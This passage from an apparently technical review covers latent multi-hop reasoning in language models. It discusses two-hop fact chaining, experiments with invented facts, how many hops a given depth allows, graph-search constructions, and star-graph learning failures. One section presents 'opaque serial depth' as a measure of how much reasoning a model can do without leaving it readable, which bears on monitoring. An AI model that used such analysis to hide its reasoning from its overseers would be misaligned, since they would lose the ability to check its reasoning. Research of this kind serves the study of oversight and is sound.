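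It also isn't clear that the models use these early answers. Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject in one run, copied activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more harm than corrupting the subject. In Llama 3, the model whose averages show the inversion, it did much less harm.

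An entity can evidently become readable before the model has derived it, so the order in which Patchscopes finds entities isn't a reliable record of the computation. The standard picture still fits two-hop questions fairly well, and the Texas swap supports it because it changed the bridge entity directly. The evidence for orderly chaining over three or four hops in ordinary language models is much weaker.

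### How a shortcut imitates a hop

An answer that appears too early may come from a shortcut, in which the model makes one lookup or none instead of the two it appears to make. Many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model can learn to connect the song with her without going through Lennon. A model may also give an answer that is common for that type of question, or have memorized the complete answer from a document in its training data.

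Biran and colleagues excluded some of these cases by giving each model incomplete versions of the question. A model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" was probably guessing a famous name, and one that gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" was probably relying on the link between the song and Ono. They dropped every question that a model could answer in either form, which removed 10% to 14% of the set.

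This control can't detect a stored answer to the complete question, since a model might need every part of the question to retrieve it. Checking that the model knows both separate facts doesn't help either, because it could know them and still not use them. To rule out a stored answer, one would have to search the training data for documents that contain the whole chain. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this is notoriously difficult at the scale of a pretraining corpus. Stored answers are a realistic concern, since *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that shortcut-like memorisation is widespread in modern models, even without explicit training on two-hop questions.

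### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. For example, they taught models that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. No text connects Russ with Showing, so the model can't have stored the answer.

They created 693 such chains and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them, with 30 paraphrases of every question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The other 243 chains tested whether the models had learned to do this.

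All four models learned the separate facts and could mostly combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on the new questions was no better than chance. In the two open models, even the probability of the right answer was no higher than it would be if the answers had been shuffled.

#### Attempts to force the chain

If the layer order of the facts were the only obstacle, about half of the chains should have worked by chance. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first fact in each chain into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy without written reasoning didn't improve. They also added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its answers didn't improve either.

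Having the facts in the right order may be necessary, but it isn't enough, which is a problem for the simplest version of the standard picture.

#### When invented facts do combine

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, but neither result clearly shows that it can chain remembered facts. In a shared document, the name Russ comes shortly before Showing, so the model can learn to predict Showing from Russ, a shortcut the experiment was meant to exclude. Accuracy fell back to chance when the two facts were separated by facts about ten other chains. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can find both by attention and doesn't have to recall either.

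The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. For instance, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they asked it who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it answered the two-hop questions correctly about 20% of the time, clearly above chance.

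No document mentions both Nadia and Odersky, so the model must have combined the facts itself. This is the clearest evidence that a language model can chain two remembered facts in a single pass. The ability is unreliable, though, because the model failed on most questions where it knew both facts.

The first version of this study, from 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*. In the revised version, Balesni and colleagues conclude instead that models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". They now say the complete failure on invented facts depends on the experimental setup, and warn that treating it as evidence of a fundamental limit would be misleading. They are equally cautious about success on real facts, because that success may come from memory.

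### A bridge that the model can say but not use

Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain why chaining works better with one invented fact than with two, but they have a hypothesis about why chains fail. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find where Hay was born, it needs "Hay" as an input to a second lookup. The two representations may differ, so the second lookup can't use the result of the first. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as input.

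Shi tested a version of this idea by changing facts that models had already learned. For example, a model is fine-tuned on the statement that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts. In 25% to 56% of their errors, they gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Japan" for the head of state. One would expect this if fine-tuning had taught them only to output that word.

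Shi also recorded a model's activation when it reads the bridge entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted it where the question describes the bridge. In untrained chains, this restored much of the second hop when done in early to middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, but didn't help in late layers. This is fairly direct support for the idea that a bridge can arrive too late, because the experimenter controlled when it arrived.

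Fine-tuning did not bring the activation at the bridge any closer to the model's normal representation of Japan. Replacing that activation with the normal representation raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on sentence-completion questions from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second hop still worked when it had a usable input.

Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the two representations together:

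$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation at layer *t* for a description such as "the country of citizenship of *s*", and $e_t(o)$ is the activation when the model reads the name of the new entity *o*. This method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. The model scored 67% when the question named the bridge entity directly, so the method recovered most of the accuracy lost between the hops.

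These results are good evidence that the form of the bridge matters as well as its timing. But they come from a single preprint and concern bridges the model already knew, such as Japan or Scala. The invented Hay has no normal representation to copy, so the total failure with two invented facts may have an additional cause.

Two studies suggest that training data affects whether a model can use the bridge entity in the second hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models fail when the second hop differs from those in the two-hop training data. Their lower layers still form the bridge correctly, but their upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an output instead of reasoning from it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* added examples to synthetic training data that map each bridge entity to itself. These examples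 let the model combine facts it had previously failed to combine, probably because it could no longer use unrelated representations for the same entity in the two hops.

### Three and four hops from scratch

These experiments mostly stop at two hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied longer chains by training small language models from scratch on facts about invented people. Their main model uses the 12-layer GPT-2 small design. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training data contains every separate fact and some questions with their answers, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test uses questions the model hasn't seen.

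The model reached about 100% accuracy on two, three and four hops, but the amount of training it needed rose steeply:

| Larger dataset | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Smallest tested training set that gave over 80% accuracy | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The same with a curriculum | Not applicable | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. They base this on only three points and tested training sets at widely spaced sizes, but the smaller dataset shows a similar trend, needing training sets 5 times larger for three hops and 20 times larger for four. With too little data, the model hardly learned the task. For example, it got 2% right after training on 20,000 four-hop questions.

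The cause seems to be the number of ways to combine relations, which is 20 for one hop and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. The model still had to combine four facts, so chain length wasn't the main difficulty. The share of possible questions needed for training also falls as chains get longer, from half at two hops to an eighth at four, and a model that had only memorised answers couldn't have answered the rest.

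#### One lookup after another

Yao and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations for four-hop questions. The probes could recover every bridge entity at the last token before the answer, but weren't very accurate at any other position. The researchers then patched in activations from questions that differed in only one entity of the chain. The effect was largest in layer 1 for the first entity, in layers 2 and 3 for the second, and in later layers for the third and fourth.

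This is the orderly chain that the standard picture describes, and patching shows that the model uses each bridge. It closely resembles the tree network's climb, except that it starts from the person in the question and moves toward an unknown answer. The result doesn't conflict with *Layer-Order Inversion*, because these models had no other task and their data offered few shortcuts.

The number of layers also limits the number of hops. Yao and colleagues trained shallower models on the smaller dataset, with as many questions as the 12-layer model had needed. The table shows their accuracy in percent:

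| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

A model needed one more layer than the number of hops to pass 90%. Path merging in graphs can cover more hops with each layer because the prompt contains all the edges and the network can join them in parallel, but here each recalled fact depends on the one before. Yao and colleagues call the depth experiment preliminary. The table shows what the models learned from a fixed amount of data, and the shallower ones might have improved with more.

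#### What a curriculum changes

Real training data contains easier questions too, so Yao and colleagues tried adding them. Mixing two- and three-hop questions in with the four-hop ones helped only a little. Training in stages helped much more, starting with two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2,000,000. Even counting the 132,000 questions added by the easier stages, the total was almost nine times smaller.

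No test question contained a shorter chain that the model had seen as a training question, so the model couldn't reuse a memorised answer for part of it. Patching at different points in training showed that the circuit for the first hop formed early, in the lowest layers, and that later stages built the other hops on top of it. Without the curriculum, the model had to develop the whole chain at once.

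The curriculum reduces the amount of data needed to learn longer chains, but four hops still took more than three. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce it on the larger dataset, where the model needed the same 200,000 and 2,000,000 questions. On the smaller dataset, models with more layers and up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the small model.

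## How many steps a fixed number of layers can hold

In the small models that Yao and colleagues trained on invented people, each extra hop took about one extra layer. That fits a common argument for why models have to write out long reasoning:

1. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers.
2. Each layer does a limited amount of serial work.
3. Each reasoning step needs a layer of its own.
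4. So a model with *L* layers can take about *L* steps in one pass.

The first two premises hold for ordinary transformers, with small qualifications. The third, which the step count depends on, is false for many tasks, including finding a path through a graph in the prompt.

### Fixed depth and limited serial work

An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for a path of three edges as for a path of 300. Only designs that repeat layers, such as looped transformers, can vary that number.

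A layer can do several operations in sequence, but only a limited number. To mix information from many positions, attention adds many numbers. If each addition combines two numbers, eight numbers take three rounds, because the first round leaves four sums, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. In general, *T* numbers take log<sub>2</sub> *T* rounds, which is 17 for a text of 131,072 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the serial work in one layer grows with log *T* + log *D*, where *D* is the length of the vector at each position, so the limit rises very slowly as the text gets longer.

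Theorists have used this to show what a fixed number of layers can't do. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another. Under widely believed conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for graphs of every size. But this doesn't settle whether a given model can solve it for graphs of 20 nodes, or of 1,000. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the size of the largest solvable graph can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

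### Doubling the distance with each layer

The idea is easiest to see in a task where the model never has to choose between branches. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, give the model a sequence such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

For one hop, the model takes the last letter, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and reads the letter that came next. Here, the earlier "a" is followed by "b". For a second hop, the model starts from that "b", finds the previous "b", and reads the "c" that follows it.

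Each hop seems to need the result of the one before, so *k* hops should take at least *k* layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with a causal mask and one attention head per layer can do it with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. It does this by following a chain from every position at once. When each position knows where its own first hop leads, it can read the pointer stored there, which tells it where its second hop leads. The next layer combines two two-hop pointers into a four-hop pointer, and the one after that reaches eight. Sixteen hops take six layers.

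Sanford and colleagues also trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Networks with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. The networks' attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof. This is good evidence that training can find the method, at least for this task, though the researchers didn't replace activations to confirm it.

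Transformers need fewer layers because they work at many positions in parallel. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. Sanford and colleagues proved that these networks need at least *k* layers for the same task unless that memory is very large. A one-layer transformer that writes a chain of thought needs to write at least *k* tokens unless it is very wide.

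Transformers probably can't do much better than logarithmic depth. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer layer can do roughly what one round of massively parallel computation can, where many machines with small memories work separately and then exchange messages. Computer scientists conjecture that such machines need about log *N* rounds to tell one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of half the size. If so, transformers of limited width need logarithmic depth for graph connectivity. Assuming the same conjecture, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that a shallower network would need vectors that grow in proportion to the graph, or an enormous number of blank tokens as workspace. With the tripling per layer that Ye and colleagues proved, the required depth is still logarithmic, but with base 3 instead of 2.

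### Searching for a goal

A path-finding network also has to choose between branches. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, by Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi, proves that a network with *k* layers can do this with a look-ahead of

$$1 + 2^{k-3} \qquad (k \ge 3)$$

The formula follows from what each layer does:

- Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal.
- Layer 2 records which nodes each node can reach in one step.
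- Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the range of these records, by the same kind of merging that Saparov and colleagues found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*.
- The last layer looks for a child of the current node whose record contains the goal.

In a six-layer model, three of the layers each double the range, taking it from 1 to 8. The step from the current node to its child adds one more, for a total of 9. The table compares this with the tree network's method, which climbs one edge per layer, and with the longest chain that Sanford and colleagues' formula allows.

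| Layers | Climbing one edge per layer | Look-ahead in Ma and Sojoudi's search | Hops in Sanford and colleagues' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 | 127 |
| 10 | 9 | 129 | 511 |

Merging has no advantage over climbing in a search with three or four layers, because the network uses the first two layers and the last for other work. With ten layers, merging reaches more than 14 times as far as climbing.

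With a look-ahead of 129, the network tests only whether the goal is within range of each child. If several pass, it takes the one with the lowest number, so it doesn't necessarily find the shortest path. If none pass, it falls back on ordinary depth-first search, which it carries out in the text it writes.

### What "can be implemented" leaves open

These theorems show that some setting of the weights would work, but not that training finds it or that a language model would have enough spare capacity for it. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can succeed, but only for a two-layer network with a fixed first layer, which has none of the layers that extend the look-ahead.

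The networks in these proofs also need fewer layers because they use more of other resources. In Ma and Sojoudi's network, the vector at each position has several entries for every node in the graph, so a graph of 10,000 nodes needs vectors with tens of thousands of entries. The network has no causal mask, whereas most language models have one.

Merrill and Sabharwal's network for connectivity needs an even larger workspace. It uses 17 layers to prepare, then repeats a pair of layers, and ends with one layer that reads the answer. The first layer of the pair checks, for every three nodes *i*, *k* and *j*, whether *i* can reach *k* and *k* can reach *j* within the current range. The second checks, for every *i* and *j*, whether any *k* worked. Each repetition doubles the range, so a graph with *n* nodes takes

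$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But the network also needs a blank token for every combination of three nodes. That comes to about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 nodes, and about 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion. The 80-layer figure therefore shows that depth wouldn't be the obstacle, not that a model with 80 layers could search such a graph.

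The fixed overhead in layers also matters. With 26 layers, this network can handle only 16 nodes, and so paths of at most 15 edges, while climbing one edge per layer would cover 25. Someone could probably find a construction that needs fewer layers, but capacity that grows exponentially with depth can still be small at the depth of a real model.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Merging works on a graph in the prompt because each edge has its own position. The network can combine C→D and D→E into C→E before it has computed whether the path goes through C. It makes many such merges in the same layer. Most are useless, but the necessary ones are available when later layers use them.

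A fact in the weights has no token position of its own, so a model can't look up Stevie Wonder's mother until it has identified him as the singer of "Superstition". To prepare the second hop in advance, it would need something like a table of everybody's mother, which it could merge with a table of every song's singer.

For small tables, this is possible. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on sequences in which each token stands for one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects. After each token, the network had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Nothing in the prompt explains what a token does, so the network has to store that in its weights. But two neighbouring rearrangements always combine into a single one, whatever order the objects were in before, so the network can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The number of layers *d* needed for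 *n* tokens fitted

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this fit, 12 layers can handle about 55 tokens and 24 layers about 310. Width helped far less, and each doubling of vector width in a six-layer network added only about seven tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal infer the method from the growth rate with depth, which is close to the 4 layers per doubling in their construction.

The difficulty with ordinary facts may be the size of the tables. In Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, each hop leads to one of 100 people, so a full table for one relation takes about 660 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits, so in principle their model could have stored whole relations and merged them, if its MLPs could combine the tables. A table that covers a million people takes about 20 million bits, but even a vector of 16,384 16-bit numbers holds only about 262,000. This makes parallel merging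 implausible for facts about the real world, but it doesn't prove that a model can't find another way.

#### What the theory proves

Yao and colleagues come closest to such a proof. In their questions, the relations come before the person's name, so the causal mask prevents the earlier positions from using the name. The last four tokens can receive information about the relations only through attention. With *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and vectors of *d* numbers with *p* bits each, attention can deliver at most 4*LpdH* bits to them.

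The proof then constructs a difficult set of relations. One moves every entity but one a step around a circle, and the other sends a particular entity on the circle to the one outside it. Chains of *k* such relations can produce at least (3/2)<sup>*k*</sup> different overall results, so it takes more than *k*/2 bits to specify which one a question calls for. That gives

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Within one model, the required number of layers therefore grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the constant of proportionality is tiny. For the GPT-2 small design, with 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem wouldn't require a second layer until a chain had more than a million hops, so it can't explain why four hops needed about five layers in the experiments.

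The proof also assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way for that dependence to help, but they leave open whether the theorem holds without the assumption. They note that Chen, Peng and Wu proved a similar limit without it, though for a more complicated task in which each function also takes a second input from the prompt.

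Yao and colleagues also make an argument using relations that rearrange five entities. Under a standard conjecture, following a chain of these relations takes more layers as the chain gets longer, but the argument doesn't show how fast the number must grow. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that logarithmic growth is enough in this case.

So the claim that chaining remembered facts takes one layer per hop is a conjecture. It is supported by small trained models, in which successive layers looked up successive entities, and by the fact that a faster method would seem to need large tables.

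### Rules with more than one condition

Merging also has limits when all the information is in the prompt. Every rule in the proof that Alice can shiver has a single condition, so the proof is a path. Classical inference engines also use rules with several conditions, such as "anything that is warm-blooded and cold shivers". To use this rule backward, a program has to prove both conditions. Each condition may depend on other rules with several conditions, so the proof becomes a tree.

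Such rules are called Horn clauses. Deciding whether a set of them is consistent is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest to speed up with parallel work of the problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can't solve these problems in general, unless every problem that ordinary computers can solve efficiently also has a very fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes, and expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much of it in one pass.

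This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect that some backward chaining has to be written out. But the result is about worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't rule out solving problems with a small set of rules in one pass.

### Counting serial operations

One layer can advance a task by one edge or by many, so it makes sense to measure serial work separately from reasoning steps. Opaque serial depth is one such measure. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into gates that each perform one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest chain of gates between one readable token and the next. Gates that work in parallel don't make the chain longer.

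Take a small MLP with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, which makes 2 operations in a row.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function again, which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which makes 3.

The depth is 9, although the network performs many more operations in total. The same method gives a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, since most of its extra parameters are used in parallel.

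Sheffield and colleagues, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, use a very similar definition but let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\right)$$

where *d* is the hidden size, the number of entries in the vector at each position, and *T* is the number of tokens. The logarithms reflect sums over the entries of a vector and over the tokens that attention reads. A model with 120 layers, a hidden size of 16,384 (2<sup>14</sup>) and 131,072 tokens (2<sup>17</sup>) has a depth of

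$$120 \times (4 \times 14 + 17 + 17) = 120 \times 90 = 10{,}800$$

The formula shows how little anything except the number of layers matters:

| Model | Operations per layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 120 layers, as above | 90 | 10,800 |
| Twice as many tokens | 91 | 10,920 |
| Twice the hidden size | 94 | 11,280 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 90 | 10,800 |
| 60 layers, looped four times | 90 | 21,600 |

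Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that.

#### What looping changes

A looped model with 60 layers and two loops has the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so looping isn't necessarily a departure from current models. However, a developer can add loops without adding parameters. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth in this way would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Pachocki's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's is therefore consistent with a substantial change.

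Looping may also help a model recall facts, a benefit the depth figure doesn't capture. If the model identifies a bridge entity too late to look up the next fact, a second loop through the same weights could still retrieve that fact.

In theory, a few loops can do more than a few written tokens. A transformer can solve graph connectivity if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the same number of written steps does not give a fixed-depth model comparable power. One reason is that there are relatively few possible texts of that length, so a shallow network could in principle check them all in parallel. A loop passes on whole vectors, which can hold far more information than a token.

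Some experimental models can increase depth much further by feeding their final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If the 120-layer model took 100 such steps before it wrote anything, its opaque depth would be 1,080,000. Recurrent layers also add depth, because they pass unreadable results from one token to the next. Redwood Research finds that Kimi-K3, an open model with recurrent layers, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and considers this somewhat concerning.

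#### Why extra tokens add width

Blank or repeated tokens in a prompt give a model more positions to work in, but each layer can still use only what lower layers have computed. A thousand extra positions allow a thousand more computations in parallel without lengthening the chain. In the formula, extra tokens affect only the logarithm of *T*, so doubling a context of 131,072 tokens adds only 120 operations to 10,800.

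Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even if the number of blank tokens grows polynomially with input length. The tokens can still help a model that has enough layers but too little workspace, as in their network for connectivity.

Tokens that the model writes itself are different, because each one starts a new chain of serial work.

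### Why 10,800 operations aren't 10,800 steps

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on serial work. A network's true depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, but nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure the depth of the circuit defined by the network's architecture, though a shallower one may exist.

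The figure also includes operations that contribute little to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth per layer because it has long chains of operations that make up very little of its total computation. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the definition. Even in a standard model, most of the 90 operations in a layer are the additions and multiplications needed for a single lookup.

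The number of reasoning steps a model can fit into its depth depends on the method it uses. If the 120-layer model climbs one edge per layer, it covers 119 edges. If it could use all its layers as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the formula would give a look-ahead of 1 + 2<sup>117</sup>, far more edges than any prompt could list. The size of its vectors would limit it long before its depth did. Both methods fit within the same 10,800 operations.

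Proving that a task is beyond a model of this depth requires showing that every method of solving it needs more serial work than the model can do. For the tasks in this section, the known lower bounds on serial work depend on unproven conjectures or have constants too small to matter at the size of real models.

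## Why models learn fewer steps than they can carry out

A ten-layer transformer can in theory search 129 edges ahead, but even large language models trained on star graphs have failed once the branches are six edges long. Separating representation, discovery and execution helps explain this gap. An architecture can represent a method if some setting of its weights would carry it out, and the proofs in the previous section show that such a setting exists. Training discovers the method if it arrives at such a setting. A trained model executes the method if it completes all the steps on a new problem. Low accuracy doesn't show which of these has failed.

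### Training that gives away the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star graph to show that models can fail to discover a solution in training. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent network Mamba to write the whole path from the centre to the goal. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models fit their training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking a branch at random.

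The researchers blame teacher forcing, the standard way to train language models. The model learns to predict each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own earlier output. In the star graph from the first section, the answer is 0, 9, 1, 5. Once the model has seen the 9, it can find the 1 by looking up the edge that leaves 9, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

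The cheat works for every node except the first. It's easy to learn, so the model soon gets the rest of the path right and learns nothing more from it. The model can then learn to plan only from the first node, which gives a weak signal. To trace back from the goal, it must get several lookups right in a row. Suppose it could learn any of ten operations at each step, such as copying the token one, two or three places before the current node, and only one is right. Three steps allow 1,000 combinations, and six allow a million. A combination with one wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so it does no better than one in which every operation is wrong.

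Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under assumptions like these, the time needed for learning grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof treats training as a brute-force search with no partial credit, which real training may not be. But several experiments support the explanation:

- They gave trained models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. Given 4 in the example, a model would continue with 7 and 2, although the goal is 5. Except on graphs with many branches, the models followed the wrong branch in this way nearly 100% of the time, so they had learned the cheat.
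- They trained models to write the path from the goal to the centre. Each node then needs only one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task.
- They replaced the answer tokens in the model's input with identical placeholders, so that it had to work out the whole path from the prompt. Most models couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they succeeded and generalised. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it built up a backward search one step at a time.

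The explanation also fits the tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, which learned from whole paths. Later nodes on those paths could also require a choice, so the network practiced short searches, which a star graph doesn't provide.

### Training on the first node alone

Leaving the rest of the path out of the answer should solve the problem if the cheat is its only cause. Xu and colleagues did this in *The Depth Ceiling* by requiring their models to output only the first node, which left no earlier answer tokens to exploit. In each training run, every graph had the same number of branches *k* and the same depth *m*, meaning the number of edges per branch. Because the depth was fixed, the models could not learn short searches first and then extend them, as Saparov and colleagues' networks could when they trained on mixed depths.

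Guessing among the centre's neighbours succeeds half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore correct accuracy for chance:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Perfect performance gives a skill of 1, and guessing gives 0. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4 with two branches and (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 with ten. A model that often outputs a node that isn't next to the centre scores below 0.

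The experiments used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, starting at a depth of three. A model moved on to the next depth only if it had beaten chance on at least one of these branch counts. Training at each depth started again from the original model, not from the one trained at the previous depth. The small transformer has 8 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.6 million parameters.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of branches learned at that depth |
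|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Each model's skill was at least 0.96 at the depths where it learned the task, and close to 0 one depth beyond the deepest of these.

The small transformer's success at three edges is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. They measured first-node accuracy on graphs with four edges per branch, and the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also fails at four. That transformer had no earlier answer nodes, so the cheat that relies on them can't be the only cause of failure. A single correct node seems to be too weak a signal for a model to discover longer searches, whether the model has exhausted the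 other signals or never had them.

#### What fails during training

The models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought accuracy up to chance. After that, accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance. In the small transformer's failed runs, error on the training graphs kept falling while error on new graphs rose, so the model was memorising individual graphs.

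The sudden jump fits the argument about combinations of operations, because a partly correct search gives almost no benefit. The small transformer failed differently with ten branches, where it never completed the first stage and so couldn't reliably output even a neighbour of the centre. The language models failed only in the second stage. The larger models handled many branches easily but could search only one or two steps deeper.

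Graph size doesn't explain the limit on depth. GPT-4o learned to solve graphs with ten branches of three edges, which have 31 nodes, but failed on graphs with two branches of six edges, which have 13.

Enlarging the small transformer did not help either. Xu and colleagues tried 16 and 32 layers, then 2, 4 and 8 attention heads, then vectors two and four times as wide. None of these versions learned to search four edges deep. Some did worse at three edges, including the eight-head version, which failed with five branches.

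Eight layers should be enough to follow four edges, since the smaller tree network climbs five edges with six layers. Extra layers would have helped if the small transformer had too few serial steps, but they don't make the right combination of lookups easier to learn.

### Going deeper than the training graphs

If training is what limits these models, a model that has learned to search should be able to search deeper than it did in training. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking the version of each language model trained on the hardest graphs it could solve and giving it deeper graphs without further training.

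Every model except Qwen 2.5 7B beat chance at least one step beyond its training depth. Qwen 3 32B, trained on five edges, stayed above chance up to eight. The abstract of *The Depth Ceiling* implies that GPT-4o's limit was also eight, but the results section puts it four steps beyond training, which would be nine. Performance declined as the graphs got deeper, so these limits are the last depths at which the models had any success above chance.

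When the researchers trained the models directly on six-edge graphs, the models' skill stayed at about 0, and the researchers report the same for seven and eight edges. So a model can carry out a six-step search that it can't discover from six-step problems. This is the best evidence that discovery and execution have separate limits, because the same models succeed or fail on the same kind of graph depending on what they trained on.

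### Evidence for a backward search

To see whether the small transformer traces backward from the goal, Xu and colleagues measured where the last position in the prompt attends when the model chooses its answer. They added up its attention across all layers and calculated what they call the backtracking ratio:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{\text{attention to edges on the correct branch}}{\text{attention to all edges}}$$

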